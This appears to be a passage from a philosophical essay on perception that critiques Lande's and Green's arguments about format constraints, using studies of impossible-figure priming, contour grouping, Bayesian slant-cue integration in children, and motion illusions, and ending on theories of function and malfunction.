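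Seamon and Carrasco later published details of the drawings in *The Effect of Study Time on Priming Possible and Impossible Figures* (1999). Forty students had rated their complexity on a seven-point scale, and another forty had rated how impossible the drawings looked. Each row of the table gives averages for twelve drawings.

| Drawings | Rated complexity | Rated impossibility | Number of lines | Priming in 1996 |
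|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched set, possible | 3.87 | 2.03 | 26.1 | Yes |
| Matched set, impossible | 4.06 | 4.88 | 16.1 | Yes |
| Contrasting set, possible | 2.52 | 1.34 | 22.3 | Yes |
| Contrasting set, impossible | 5.32 | 5.41 | 23.7 | No |

Lande says the 1996 study controlled for objective measures of complexity as well as apparent complexity, but these figures show that the matched objects were alike only in apparent complexity. The impossible ones had ten fewer lines on average, and fewer angles too. In the contrasting set, possible and impossible objects had about the same number of lines, yet the impossible ones looked far more complex. Impossibility itself seems to make an object look complex, perhaps because vision has trouble finding a consistent shape. If so, matching objects for apparent complexity may favour the impossible objects that cause the least trouble. The ratings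 fit this, since the impossible objects in the matched set looked somewhat less impossible than those in the contrasting set.

The study therefore does not show that the earlier lack of priming was due to complexity rather than impossibility. But it is still a problem for the idea that vision can never represent an impossible object as a whole. If priming on this test requires a description of the whole object, as Schacter and colleagues assumed, then priming for even a few impossible objects refutes that idea.

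That assumption is open to doubt, however, because someone who remembers the one corner where two surfaces conflict has enough information to answer "impossible" without a description of the whole object. Schacter and colleagues based their assumption partly on an earlier experiment, in which participants showed priming after judging which way an object faced but not after comparing its numbers of horizontal and vertical lines. But that priming was for possible objects, and no single corner can show that an object is possible, so priming for impossible objects might work differently.

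If complex impossible objects are merely hard to represent, more study time might help. Seamon and Carrasco tested this with eighty students, who saw each drawing three times, for a total of between 0.9 and 30 seconds. Possible objects showed priming at every duration. Impossible objects as a group never did, and at most durations people classified the studied ones less accurately than the new ones. They then divided the impossible objects by apparent complexity. The simpler ones showed priming after 30 seconds, with 72 per cent correct for studied objects against 61 per cent for new ones. For the more complex ones the figures were 61 and 77 per cent, so studying them seemed to make people less accurate at classifying them.

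The result for simpler objects is weak evidence, because it comes from five studied drawings at one of four durations, in an analysis that Seamon and Carrasco devised after the experiment. The result for complex objects is what we would expect from a structural bar, but 30 seconds may also have been too short. Longer study times might not show which explanation is right, since the students already found the 30-second condition visually tiring.

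A bias in people's answers may also have hidden some priming of impossible objects. Following an earlier analysis by Ratcliff and McKoon, Seamon and Carrasco suggest that people tend to answer "possible" when a drawing is familiar. This bias would raise their scores on studied possible objects and lower them on studied impossible ones, where it could cancel a real benefit of study. Schacter and colleagues had considered such a bias and found almost no correlation (−0.06) across their eighteen conditions between the gain for possible objects and the loss for impossible ones. If a bias explained both, they should have risen and fallen together. This is good evidence that bias does not account for all the priming of possible objects, but the average of zero for impossible objects could still combine a small benefit with a small bias. Soldan, Hilton and Stern (2009), in *Bias effects in the possible/impossible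 object decision test with matching objects*, note that researchers have replicated the basic difference many times and still disagree about its cause.

Lande argues that even the explanation from complexity depends on claims about structure. On one theory, an object looks complex because its representation has many constituents, which make it take more time and effort to form. But only a representation with a possible structure has a definite number of constituents. So anyone who claims that a representation is too complex to form in the time available must accept that it is well-formed. This follows if the theory is right, but judging by the numbers of lines in the drawings, apparent complexity may have another source. An impossible object might look complex because the visual system repeatedly fails to fit its parts together, and in that case its apparent complexity would not imply that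 a representation of the whole is possible.

The priming experiments thus provide little support for a general rule against representing impossible objects, though they are compatible with a narrower rule against representing extreme cases. What people consciously see when they look at drawings of these objects is a separate question.

### Is good continuation a rule or an expectation?

Research on contours offers a more precise candidate for a rule of combination. In a 1993 experiment, Field, Hayes and Hess showed people displays full of small striped patches. Most patches had random positions and orientations, but in some displays a few lay along a smooth path. People could detect the path only if neighbouring patches were close enough together and sufficiently aligned. In the researchers' model of these limits, the "association field", two patches can link if their orientations differ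 by no more than about 60 degrees, the distance between them is no more than about seven times their own length, and they lie roughly along a smooth curve that does not switch between bending left and bending right.

Lande turns this model into a rule of syntax. The representation of a long contour is an ordered sequence of representations of fragments, and a sequence is well-formed if and only if each neighbouring pair is aligned in the way the model specifies. Two distant fragments can therefore belong to the same contour if other fragments link them. This explains why two line segments look like parts of one contour when suitable segments lie between them, but look unrelated when the other segments are arranged differently. Lande illustrates this effect with a display based on work by Geisler and Super.

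Lande says that good continuation, the Gestalt psychologists' name for this preference for smooth curves, belongs to the "grammar" of contours and is not simply a rule of inference. The proposal resembles a format explanation of the Exclusion Law. Someone who sees scattered, misaligned lines can think that they belong to one contour, or believe it because a friend says so, but cannot see them as one. If Lande is right, the rules for combining visual representations exclude something that the rules for combining thoughts allow.

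But the detection experiments do not show that people cannot represent a misaligned path. Finding a path among many distracting patches is demanding, and people may fail because the search is too hard. Lande's own proviso about limited resources applies here.

The 60-degree limit may also be less like a rule than it seems. Some probabilistic models of contour grouping take the likelihood of two fragments' positions and orientations if they belong to the same contour, and divide it by the likelihood if they are unrelated. The higher this ratio, the more strongly the fragments bind. A sharp bend makes the ratio low, but rules out a link only if such a bend has zero probability within a contour. On these models, good continuation is an expectation that contours are smooth, which works much like a prior.

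Gradual changes in performance would not by themselves decide between the two accounts, because a strict limit can also produce a smooth curve if the estimates it applies to are noisy. Suppose vision had a strict limit of 60 degrees, but its estimates of the angle between two fragments varied randomly with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. It would then link fragments that differed by 55 degrees about 84 per cent of the time, and fragments that differed by 65 degrees about 16 per cent of the time.

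Statistics from natural scenes do not settle the question either. Lande cites studies by Geisler, Perry and colleagues, among others, as evidence that good continuation closely matches how likely two fragments are to belong to the same object. An expectation learned from experience would show this match, but a fixed rule might too, if evolution or early development had fitted it to the same environment.

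A better test would add other evidence that two badly aligned fragments belong together, for instance by giving them the same unusual colour and moving them in step. If the limit is an expectation, strong enough evidence should lead people to see the fragments as neighbouring parts of one contour. If it is a rule, people might see the fragments as a group but should never see them as neighbouring parts of one contour.

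Corners seem to conflict with a strict limit of 60 degrees between the orientations of neighbouring fragments. The sides of a square differ in orientation by 90 degrees, yet people see its outline as a single boundary, and Lande says that the association field also explains how people represent contours with corners. The limit could still hold if a corner were treated as a special kind of fragment. If instead the sides link up because they visibly touch, then contact between lines can outweigh poor alignment, which is what we would predict if good continuation were only an expectation.

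In *Mental structures*, Lande treats structural requirements as absolute for simplicity, but allows that there could be soft structural constraints and degrees of structural permissibility. Lande also mentions probabilistic models in *Contours of Vision* but sets them aside. Whether structural requirements are absolute or a matter of degree matters for the laws of appearance. If well-formedness comes in degrees, a jagged contour might be slightly ill-formed, and the contrast between format constraints and soft computational constraints would no longer be sharp.

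A simpler way to accommodate the probabilistic models is to separate the structure of contour representations from the requirement of alignment. The evidence for structure does not depend on a strict limit. People detect the fragments of a contour more quickly and accurately than scattered fragments, and they shift attention more easily between parts of one whole. This suggests that the representations of those parts belong to a larger representation. The larger representation could be an ordered sequence in which any two fragments can be neighbours, while an expectation of smoothness determines which sequences vision normally forms. A representation of a jagged contour would then be well-formed but improbable, and vision could form it if the evidence were strong enough.

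## Soft constraints: how a strong expectation can be broken without fault

A strong expectation may also help to explain why nothing looks both round and square. Rules of format may keep each representation consistent, but Green argues in *Empirical Explanations of the Laws of Appearance* that something else must keep separate representations consistent with one another. Green proposes a "hybrid approach" that combines format with regularities in the environment and limits on how the visual system processes information.

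### Limits on processing and help from the environment

A computational constraint is a stable limit on how information flows in a system, whatever information the system is handling. One of Green's examples is the claim that beliefs cannot affect perception. Pylyshyn, in *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?*, defends this claim for "early vision", the part of the visual system that works out the three-dimensional layout of surfaces. Pylyshyn accepts that expectations influence where people attend and what they conclude from what they see, but holds that they do not change what early vision computes.

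Green counts format constraints as computational constraints, since a system's format may be part of how it computes. A soft constraint is a computational constraint that lies outside the format, so a system can break it without producing an ill-formed representation. Soft constraints need not be weak. Pylyshyn's limit might never fail in a healthy adult, but if a belief did make a road look steeper, the result would be an ordinary representation of a steeper road.

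Green describes several ways in which soft constraints could keep experience coherent. Vision might calculate one property from another. For example, if it worked out the colours of surfaces from relations such as "bluer than", people would not see A as pure blue and B as pure green while also seeing B as bluer than A. Format alone does not explain that principle. Two representations might also share an input. If the viewer-centred and object-centred codes for shape start from the same map of contours, they could differ about an angle but probably not about whether an outline is closed. Vision might also compare separate estimates of one property and bring them closer together, which Green calls conflict resolution.

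An ecological constraint is a regularity of the environment that makes separately formed representations tend to agree without any such adjustment. People can judge a surface's slant (how far it leans away from facing them) from at least two cues. One is texture, because the tiles of a floor look smaller and more tightly packed as the floor recedes. The other is binocular disparity, the small differences between the images in the two eyes. Even if vision processed these cues separately, the two estimates would usually be close, because most surfaces have a fairly even texture and the laws of optics link both cues to the true slant.

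They differ when the regularity fails. *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration* (Landy, Banks and Knill, 2011) gives the example of looking straight at a photograph of a slanted, textured surface. The texture in the picture indicates a slant, but disparity indicates that the photograph faces the viewer. A visual system that relied only on the environment to keep its estimates in agreement would form two conflicting slant estimates, even though it had processed each cue in the usual way.

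### Size without distance

Green's first example of a soft constraint is about size. An object that takes up two degrees of the visual field is about 35 centimetres across if it is 10 metres away, but about 70 if it is 20 metres away. If vision works out size from the size of the retinal image and an estimate of distance, it would normally represent an object's size only when it also represented its distance. Green suggests that direct stimulation of the relevant brain areas might produce a representation of size without one of distance. This representation need not be ill-formed, and might contribute to recognizing and categorizing objects in the usual way.

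Green presents this as a possibility and cites no case in which it has happened. In the terms of Lande's work on mental structure, the example assumes that distance is a cue to size, not a constituent of the representation of size. If distance were a constituent, a representation of size without it would be ill-formed. Green's test is whether later processes can use the representation normally. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since people can often understand ungrammatical sentences.

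Patients with Bálint's syndrome, which follows brain damage, may be a real case of the same kind. They can reliably identify objects' shapes but have trouble saying where the objects are, even whether they are on the left or the right. Green uses these patients to explain when the Perspectival Law might fail. The format of a viewer-centred representation of shape plausibly requires it to include direction, but the format of an object-centred one does not. Vision normally forms both, perhaps because it derives the object-centred representation from the viewer-centred one, or because almost anything that provides cues for one also provides cues for the other. If brain damage removed only the viewer-centred representation, a person might see a shape without seeing where it is.

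Some patients describe their experience this way. But the philosopher Craig French argues that they see locations, but only one object's location at a time. If French is wrong, these patients are better evidence for soft constraints than the imagined stimulation, because their representations of shape clearly still support recognition.

### Averaging two estimates

Green's other example is about conflict resolution, and the mathematics behind it matters to the argument. Suppose that texture indicates a slant of 30° and disparity a slant of 50°, and that each estimate has random error with a standard deviation of 4°. If both are unbiased estimates of a single slant, and their errors are independent and follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the most precise way to combine them is a weighted average. Landy and colleagues define a cue's reliability as r = 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation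 of its error. Each cue's weight is its share of the total reliability:

weight of texture = r(texture) / [r(texture) + r(disparity)]

Here the cues are equally reliable, so the combined estimate is 40°. Its standard deviation is about 2.8°, smaller than that of either cue. If the texture estimate had a standard deviation of 8° instead, texture would have a weight of only one fifth and the combined estimate would be 46°.

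*Slant from texture and disparity cues* (Hillis, Watt and colleagues, 2004) tested this model in adults, and Landy and colleagues include it among several studies in which people combined cues optimally.

Simple averaging assumes that there is only one slant to estimate. To allow for disagreement, we can give the system two slants, one for each cue, along with a coupling prior. A prior is the probability that a system gives to a state of the world before the current evidence, and a coupling prior concerns how closely two estimated quantities should agree. In a simple version, the difference between the two slants follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation, or width, of 2°. The system then keeps the following share of the measured conflict:

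2² / (2² + 4² + 4²) = 4/36 = 1/9

The numerator is the variance the prior allows for a real difference, and the denominator adds the variance from errors in the two cues. The system keeps about 2.2° of the 20° conflict, so its estimates become 38.9° and 41.1°. If the prior had a width of zero, the system would keep none of the conflict, and both estimates would be 40°.

Sharp divergence between the cues does not swamp a Gaussian coupling prior, although Green says that an imperfect coupling prior "can be swamped" in this way. The system here keeps one ninth of the conflict whatever its size, so a 5° conflict shrinks to about 0.6° and a 45° conflict shrinks to 5°. More precise evidence can outweigh the prior. If the error in each cue fell to 0.5°, the system would keep eight ninths of the conflict, and the estimates would be 31.1° and 48.9°.

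A large conflict can override the prior only if the prior gives more probability to very large differences than this narrow Gaussian does. One simple way to do this, while still strongly favouring agreement, is to use a mixture of two possibilities. Landy and colleagues describe a prior of this kind for deciding whether a sight and a sound come from the same place. For slant, such a prior might give a probability of 99 per cent to exact agreement and 1 per cent to a difference drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30°.

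If the slants agree exactly, only errors in the cues can produce a conflict, and the measured difference has a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7°. A 30° conflict would then be extremely unlikely. If the slants can differ, the standard deviation is √(30² + 4² + 4²), or about 30.5°, and a 30° conflict would not be unusual. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of 99 to 1 by the ratio of the two likelihoods. The table shows the resulting probability of exact agreement and how much of the conflict remains, on average, under each prior.

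| Measured conflict | Probability of exact agreement (mixture) | Conflict kept (mixture) | Conflict kept (Gaussian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 99.7% | 0.01° | 0.6° |
| 20° | 56% | 8.5° | 2.2° |
| 30° | 0.07% | 29.0° | 3.3° |

With the mixture, the system treats small conflicts almost as if agreement were certain. But if texture indicated 25° and disparity 55°, the estimates would stay close to the measurements, at about 25.5° and 54.5°. The system uses the same procedure in both cases. The small probability of disagreement is essential, because if it were zero, no evidence could raise it, and the expectation would be hard to distinguish from a rule.

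Whether it is optimal to keep a conflict also depends on the system's goal. Landy and colleagues define an optimal decision as one that minimizes expected loss, so which decision is optimal depends on how bad each kind of error is. If two systems have the same prior and the same evidence, with a 20° conflict, they can still differ in their optimal estimates. A system that minimizes the average squared error would estimate 35.8° and 44.2°. A system that mainly aims to choose correctly between agreement and disagreement would choose agreement, which is slightly more probable, and estimate 40° for both.

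A flat surface has only one slant, so it is less obvious what a difference between the two slants would mean. The photograph does have two, that of the paper and that of the surface in the picture. In other cases, a conflict is a sign that one of the cues is misleading. For example, people tend to interpret an ellipse as a circle seen at a slant, which is usually right. If disparity indicates a slightly different slant, it makes sense to compromise. But if disparity indicates a very different slant, the figure is probably not a circle, and the best estimate is close to the one from disparity alone. The system then arrives at a single slant and a different interpretation of the object's shape.

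A large conflict can therefore lead a system to drop one cue instead of keeping two conflicting estimates, and adults sometimes do this. *Proscription supports robust perceptual integration by suppression in human visual cortex* describes an experiment by Girshick and Banks in which perceived slant first moved away from the more reliable cue as the conflict grew, then returned to it. But in *Perceptual Incongruence Influences Bistability and Cortical Activation*, people typically reported an intermediate slant for conflicts of 20° and even 40°. So there is no single size of conflict at which adults stop averaging.

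### Do people lose the separate estimates?

If vision keeps only the average of two cues, some surfaces that differ in both should be impossible to tell apart. For example, if the cues are equally reliable, a surface whose texture indicates a slant of 30° and whose disparity indicates 50° should look the same as one where both indicate 40°. Hillis, Ernst and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in *Combining sensory information* (2002) by asking adults to pick out the odd stimulus on any basis they liked. They found that people lose information about the individual cues when both are visual, but not when one comes from vision and the other from touch. This fits Green's example of a mug that looks cylindrical but feels flat at the back.

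The loss is only partial, though. Burge, Hillis and colleagues found in *Disparity and Texture Gradients are Combined in Two Ways* that a single estimate of slant does not fully explain how well adults detect conflicts between disparity and texture. In separate tasks, people looked for a surface that differed in any way, one that differed in slant, and one that differed in texture. Burge and colleagues conclude that adults have access to two combinations of the cues. They use a weighted average to judge slant, while a second combination, which depends on the difference between the cues, makes the texture look stretched. A conflict can therefore be visible without the surface seeming to have two slants.

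In *Fusion of visual cues is not mandatory in children*, Nardini, Bedford and Mareschal (2010) studied how this ability develops. In their first experiment, 92 people (adults and children aged 6, 8, 10 or 12) saw two planes and judged which was closer to horizontal. The researchers asked them to imagine two roads and choose the one that would be easier to walk along. They measured the smallest difference in slant that each person could detect with 75 per cent accuracy, using disparity, texture or both.

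Only the 12-year-olds and adults did significantly better with both cues than with either cue alone, and their results matched the prediction for optimal averaging. The 10-year-olds did not do significantly better with both cues than with their best single cue, and did significantly worse than that prediction. Like the 12-year-olds and adults, however, they relied more on texture for steeply slanted planes, where texture is more informative. The 8-year-olds showed no such change, and the 6-year-olds relied more on texture when it was less informative.

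A second experiment tested whether people could still use the separate cues when these conflicted. Twenty 6-year-olds and twenty adults judged whether two discs, one with a slant of 45°, had the same slant. In the conflict condition, when the other disc was different, its texture indicated a greater slant and its disparity a smaller one. Adults did worse in this condition than with either cue alone, as we would expect if they averaged the two. They did slightly better than complete fusion would predict, which suggests that they kept some access to the single cues, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

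The 6-year-olds' performance in the conflict condition fell between their scores for the two single cues. It fitted a model in which the children responded to the cues separately, but not one in which they averaged the cues. Nardini and colleagues conclude that keeping the cues separate let the children make judgements that adults found nearly impossible.

But to make the task equally difficult for both groups, Nardini and colleagues changed the slant of the discs by 12.5° for adults and 25° for children. In the conflict condition, the two cues therefore differed by 25° for adults and 50° for children. Under a mixture prior, the larger conflict alone could have led the children to keep the estimates apart. This explanation is less likely because 6-year-olds in both experiments did no better with two agreeing cues than with one, so there is little sign that they combined cues even without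 a conflict.

A third experiment found a possible advantage of keeping cues separate. Adults judged difficult differences in slant more accurately with both cues than with either cue alone, but not faster. Six-year-olds were not more accurate with both cues, but they responded faster to the most difficult displays, as if they used whichever cue was available first. Inattention is unlikely to explain the children's results, since they were correct on more than 98 per cent of the easiest trials.

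In *Late Development of Cue Integration Is Linked to Sensory Fusion in Cortex*, Dekker, Ban and colleagues (2015) looked for brain changes that might explain this development. They studied how children judge depth from disparity and relative motion, rather than slant from disparity and texture. The children saw squares made of moving dots in front of or behind a background. The two cues indicated the same depth in some displays and opposite depths in others. In a third kind of display, one cue indicated depth while the other indicated that the square was level with the background.

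Dekker and colleagues used two tests for fusion. The first compares performance when the cues agree with performance when they conflict. A child who fuses the cues should do better when they agree, because averaging opposite depths should cancel them out. The second compares performance on agreeing cues with a prediction for separate cues, based on Pythagoras' theorem. If the cues are kept separate, a child with sensitivities of 3 to disparity and 4 to motion should have a sensitivity of 5 to both together. A child who fuses the cues should exceed this prediction, because in the displays with one informative cue, the other cue pulls the estimate towards zero depth.

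Among the 103 children with reported results, the group aged 10.5 to 12 passed both tests. The groups aged 6 to 8.5 and 8.5 to 10.5 passed neither, and the older of these two had a lower sensitivity to agreeing cues than the prediction for separate cues.

The researchers then scanned the brains of 29 children aged 8 to 12 and trained a computer program to tell near squares from far ones using patterns of brain activity. Activity in V3B, an area of visual cortex that shows signs of fusing depth cues in adults, passed both tests in children over 10.5 years old. No visual area passed both in younger children, although when only one cue indicated depth, the program could use their V3B activity to tell near from far about as well as it could with older children. The children were doing an unrelated task in the scanner, so the change seems to lie in visual processing and not just in how they make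 decisions.

### Green's argument from the children

Green uses this research to argue that a visual system can break a constraint on coherence while functioning optimally. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. At around the age of ten, a child's visual system has a strong but imperfect coupling prior on slant from texture and slant from disparity.
2. This prior is a computational constraint that favours agreement between the two estimates.
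3. When the cues diverge sharply enough, the evidence swamps the prior and the system keeps conflicting estimates.
4. In doing so, the system functions optimally given its prior, so there is no malfunction.
5. We should posit ill-formed visual representations only where we can identify a malfunction or processing failure.
6. We therefore have no good reason to regard the conflicting estimates as ill-formed.
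7. The coupling prior is therefore not a format constraint.

The experiments do not establish the first step. Nardini and colleagues explain their results without a coupling prior. Green cites Dekker and colleagues for the claim that the two estimates of slant influence each other at around age ten, but Dekker and colleagues did not measure slant and found no evidence of fusion in children aged 8.5 to 10.5. The 10-year-olds in the earlier study are better evidence, because they relied more on texture when it was more reliable. But this does not show that the estimates influenced each other, because a child who followed texture on some trials and disparity on others would show the same average shift.

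If the 10-year-olds had a strong coupling prior, having both cues should also have improved their performance, but it did not do so significantly. In the worked example, each separate estimate has an error of 4°, and perfect fusion reduces it to 2.8°. A Gaussian coupling prior with a width of 2° would still reduce it to about 3.0°, which is most of the possible gain, and the mixture prior would do even better when the cues agreed. A much weaker prior, with a width of 10°, would reduce the error only to about 3.75°, an improvement that an experiment could easily miss. But a prior that weak would not be the "high but imperfect confidence" that Green describes.

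Dekker and colleagues' results are less decisive on this point because even their displays with one informative cue contained a conflict. If that conflict was large enough to override a mixture prior, children with such a prior might not have performed better than predicted for separate cues.

The main alternative is that the mechanism for fusing cues is immature. Dekker and colleagues consider whether children are still learning that the two cues have a common cause, which is close to Green's proposal. They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because disparity and relative motion are usually highly correlated, so children should learn the connection early. Fusion also develops at about the same age for other pairs of cues, both within vision and across the senses. This suggests a general limit on how quickly the brain matures, although experience matters too. Kittens raised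 in the dark do not develop the usual neural signs of combining sight and sound. But adult cats that lacked visual experience develop these signs much faster than young animals do once they are exposed to matching sights and sounds.

Another possibility is that a child's cues disagree systematically. *Internal biases are linked to disrupted cue combination in children and adults* tested whether children aged 7 to 10 gain less from combining disparity and texture if one cue makes surfaces look steeper to them than the other does. Such disagreement could fit with a coupling prior, since a child whose estimates often differed would have good reason not to expect them to agree closely. It could also explain a failure to combine cues without a coupling prior.

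Testing the same children with cue conflicts of different sizes would help decide between these explanations. If the children have a strong mixture prior, they should combine cues that differ slightly but not cues that differ greatly. If the mechanism is immature, they should combine cues poorly even when the cues agree.

Autistic adolescents may fit Green's description better than younger children. In *Flexible integration of visual cues in adolescents with autism spectrum disorder*, Bedford and colleagues used a task similar to the one Nardini and colleagues gave adults. According to *The Integration of Occlusion and Disparity Information for Judging Depth in Autism*, typically developing adolescents judged slant more precisely when the cues agreed and less precisely when they conflicted. Autistic adolescents showed the same benefit from agreement but did not respond to conflict in the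 typical way. We would expect this selective combination from a mixture prior that gives more weight to disagreement, but other mechanisms could also stop people from averaging conflicting cues.

Green's claim that keeping conflicting estimates need not be a malfunction has some support even without a coupling prior. Nardini and colleagues suggest that the developing visual system is optimized for speed and for detecting conflicts between the senses, while the adult system is optimized for precision. As children grow, their eyes move further apart, which changes how disparity relates to slant. If children could still detect conflicts between disparity and texture, they could use those conflicts to recalibrate the two cues. Nardini and colleagues acknowledge that no one had directly tested whether fusing cues prevents this recalibration.

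However, if this explanation is right and 6-year-olds do not expect the cues to agree, they break no constraint when their estimates conflict. Their results would show that a visual system can keep two conflicting estimates without malfunctioning, but not that a soft constraint had been overridden. The results also would not show that adults lack a format constraint on slant, because the format of visual representations might change as the brain matures.

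It is also unclear whether the children represented one disc as having two slants. The experiment shows that they could use information from each cue, but they might have done so by noticing the texture pattern, without forming a second estimate of slant. Green says that conflicting estimates may guide action in the normal way, but neither study of children tested this.

The children are therefore not yet a clear example of a system that breaks a soft constraint while functioning optimally. Such a system is mathematically possible, however. With a mixture prior, it could combine its estimates in almost every ordinary situation and keep them apart when the conflict was extreme, and both responses would be optimal given its own assumptions. Concluding that its conflicting estimates are well-formed would still require Green's fifth step, which depends on what counts as a malfunction.

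## Ill-formed, inaccurate, malfunctioning and suboptimal

Green claims that the children's visual systems function optimally, infers that they do not malfunction, and concludes that their conflicting slant estimates are well-formed. But being optimal, being free of malfunction and being well-formed are different things, and all three differ from being accurate.

A digital clock illustrates the differences between inaccuracy, malfunction and ill-formedness. If nobody puts the clock forward in spring, its display will be inaccurate but well-formed, and the clock will be working properly. A clock that has stopped at 3:10 is malfunctioning, yet its display is accurate twice a day. A display of "3:75" would be ill-formed rather than inaccurate, because there is no such time for it to represent.

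A result is suboptimal if it is worse than the available evidence allowed. Suppose a visual system has two estimates of a slant, one from texture with a standard deviation of 8° and one from disparity with a standard deviation of 4°. If it weights them by their reliability, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 3.6°. If it takes a plain average, the standard deviation is about 4.5°, which is worse than using disparity alone. But the plain average is still a well-formed estimate, and it can be exactly right by chance. If the system's function is to take plain averages, it is not malfunctioning either.

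### Illusions that an ideal observer would share

An estimate can also be false even when no better one was available. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, argued that several errors in how people see motion are estimates of this kind. They modelled an "ideal observer", a procedure that makes the best possible use of its evidence given its assumptions. Their model assumes that image measurements contain random error and that slow movements are more common than fast ones.

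At low contrast the measurements carry less information about speed, so the prior for slow motion has more influence. For stripes drifting across a screen, the model's equation simplifies to:

estimated speed = true speed × c² / (c² + k)

Here c is the contrast of the stripes, and k is a constant that is larger when the measurements are noisier and smaller when the prior allows for a wider range of speeds. If k is 0.01, for example, and the stripes move at 10 degrees per second, the model estimates their speed as about 9.6 at a contrast of 50 per cent, but only 5 at a contrast of 10 per cent. In experiments, people also see low-contrast stripes as moving more slowly than high-contrast ones.

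The same prior explains why a narrow rhombus moving horizontally seems to move horizontally if it has high contrast but diagonally if it is faint. A fat rhombus seems to move more or less horizontally in both cases. The movement of a straight edge is ambiguous, because sliding an edge along its own length changes nothing in the middle of it. Each edge is therefore compatible with a range of velocities, and the true velocity of the rhombus is the one compatible with all its edges. In a narrow rhombus the edges are nearly parallel, so their ranges are nearly the same. If the edges are also faint, many velocities fit almost equally well, and the prior favours a slower, diagonal one. The edges of a fat rhombus differ more in orientation, so the prior has less influence.

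The model has one adjustable number, the ratio of the measurement error to the width of the prior. Weiss and colleagues set it by hand for each experiment, which makes a close fit less impressive. But no setting makes the model more accurate about narrow rhombuses than fat ones, or about faint rhombuses than bold ones, so the pattern of errors does not depend on tuning. The model is less reliable about the exact size of the errors. When people compared two sets of stripes, their judgements depended on the ratio of the contrasts and hardly on the overall contrast, which the simple model does not predict. A later version that used each person's perceived contrast instead of the physical contrast matched their judgements more closely.

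In a commentary on the paper, Geisler noted that researchers usually interpret such illusions as errors of an imprecise neural mechanism. Weiss and colleagues instead attributed them to a strategy that is "optimal under reasonable assumptions". This claim of optimality depends on the prior and the model of the noise, and they acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for either.

An estimate can be the best one given a prior and still be poor if the prior does not fit the environment. Suppose measurements of velocity have a typical error of 10 km/h, and a system's prior is that true velocities vary around zero by about the same amount, counting movement to the left as negative. Its best policy is to halve every measurement. If the prior is right, this reduces the typical error from 10 km/h to about 7. But if velocities in a new environment vary by 40 km/h, the same policy gives a typical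 error of about 21 km/h, about twice what the system would get by using the raw measurements.

Optimality depends on a system's resources as well as its goal. If a system can store only ten speeds, choosing the nearest one may be the best it can do, even though a system with a finer scale could do better with the same evidence.

### What fixes a function

Someone who sees faint stripes move at half their real speed is making a large error. Whether their visual system is malfunctioning depends on its function, and philosophers disagree about what determines a system's function.

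According to Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, selection history determines a biological part's function. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but its function is to pump, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) quotes a passage in which Neander writes that a biological part malfunctions when it cannot do what selection favoured it for. By this definition, a healthy eye that detects nothing in a dark room is not malfunctioning, because it could detect things if there were light.

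Robert Cummins defines function without reference to history, as whatever a part contributes to some capacity of a larger system that we want to explain. The heart's function is pumping when we explain circulation, and making sounds when we explain how doctors diagnose heart disease. Millikan objects that this account has trouble with malfunction. A heart that cannot pump contributes nothing to circulation, so it seems to have no function to fail at. Paul Davies argues that accounts based on selection history explain malfunction no better.

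The question takes a different form for computers because they have designers. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, argue that malfunction in the usual sense is only one type of computational error. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, summarize the 2013 classification, which distinguishes hardware breakdowns from errors in specifying or designing a program and from "slips" (errors of syntax or meaning in the code).

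Suppose a programmer writes a program to calculate factorials but uses addition instead of multiplication. The factorial of 4 should be 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, but if the program counts the factorial of 0 as 1, as is standard, it will return 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 11. The computer has carried out every instruction correctly, and any other computer that runs the program will give the same answer. Floridi and colleagues conclude that individual copies of software cannot malfunction, because the fault always lies in the design or the hardware.

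In *Mechanistic miscomputation*, Dewhurst denies that the computer in such a case has even miscomputed. On Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation, a physical system computes if it has the function of manipulating vehicles according to a rule. Dewhurst argues that an error by someone outside the mechanism, such as a programmer, cannot make it miscompute if it is in good physical order.

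The table applies these accounts to a single error: stripes moving at 10 degrees per second seem to move at 5. In one case, the viewer is healthy and the stripes are faint. In the other, the stripes are bold, but brain damage has made the viewer's measurements of motion as noisy as they would normally be for faint stripes.

| Account | Healthy viewer, faint stripes | Damaged viewer, bold stripes |
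|---|---|---|
| Selection history | No malfunction, if selection favoured a low average error | Malfunction, because the damaged part can no longer do what selection favoured it for |
| Contribution to a present capacity | No failure in estimating speed with a low average error, but a failure in comparing speeds across contrasts | The damaged part contributes less than usual, but it is unclear that it still has the function it fails to perform |
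| Fresco and Primiero | A design error if the specification is to give the true speed, and no error if it is to give the best estimate | The equivalent of a hardware breakdown |
| Dewhurst | No miscomputation, because the mechanism follows its rule | A miscomputation, if the damage makes the mechanism depart from its rule |

The accounts disagree more about the healthy viewer than about the damaged one. Fresco and Primiero's account is also hard to apply to a brain, because nobody wrote a specification for one. If selection history replaces the designer, someone still has to establish whether selection favoured true estimates of speed or merely estimates that were good enough on average.

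The damaged viewer's estimate may still be optimal if the later stages of vision make the best use of the poor measurements they receive. Similarly, if an injury left someone with an absurdly strong prior expectation of slow motion, their estimates could be optimal given that prior, even though the injury had caused a malfunction.

This reveals a gap in Green's argument. Green argues that because the children's visual systems function optimally given their prior, they do not malfunction. That follows only if the prior arose in the normal way. This is plausible for the children, since a coupling prior that grows stronger with age would probably be a product of ordinary learning, but it would not be plausible for every system that functions optimally given its prior.

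### An illusion in the wrong direction

Perception moves towards the prior in the motion illusions, but away from it in the size–weight illusion. When people lift two objects of equal weight that seem to be made of the same material, the smaller one feels heavier. The illusion persists even when people know that the weights are equal, and after their hands have adjusted to the real weights. People expect larger objects to weigh more, so combining this expectation with the evidence should make the larger object feel heavier. Some researchers therefore called the illusion "anti-Bayesian".

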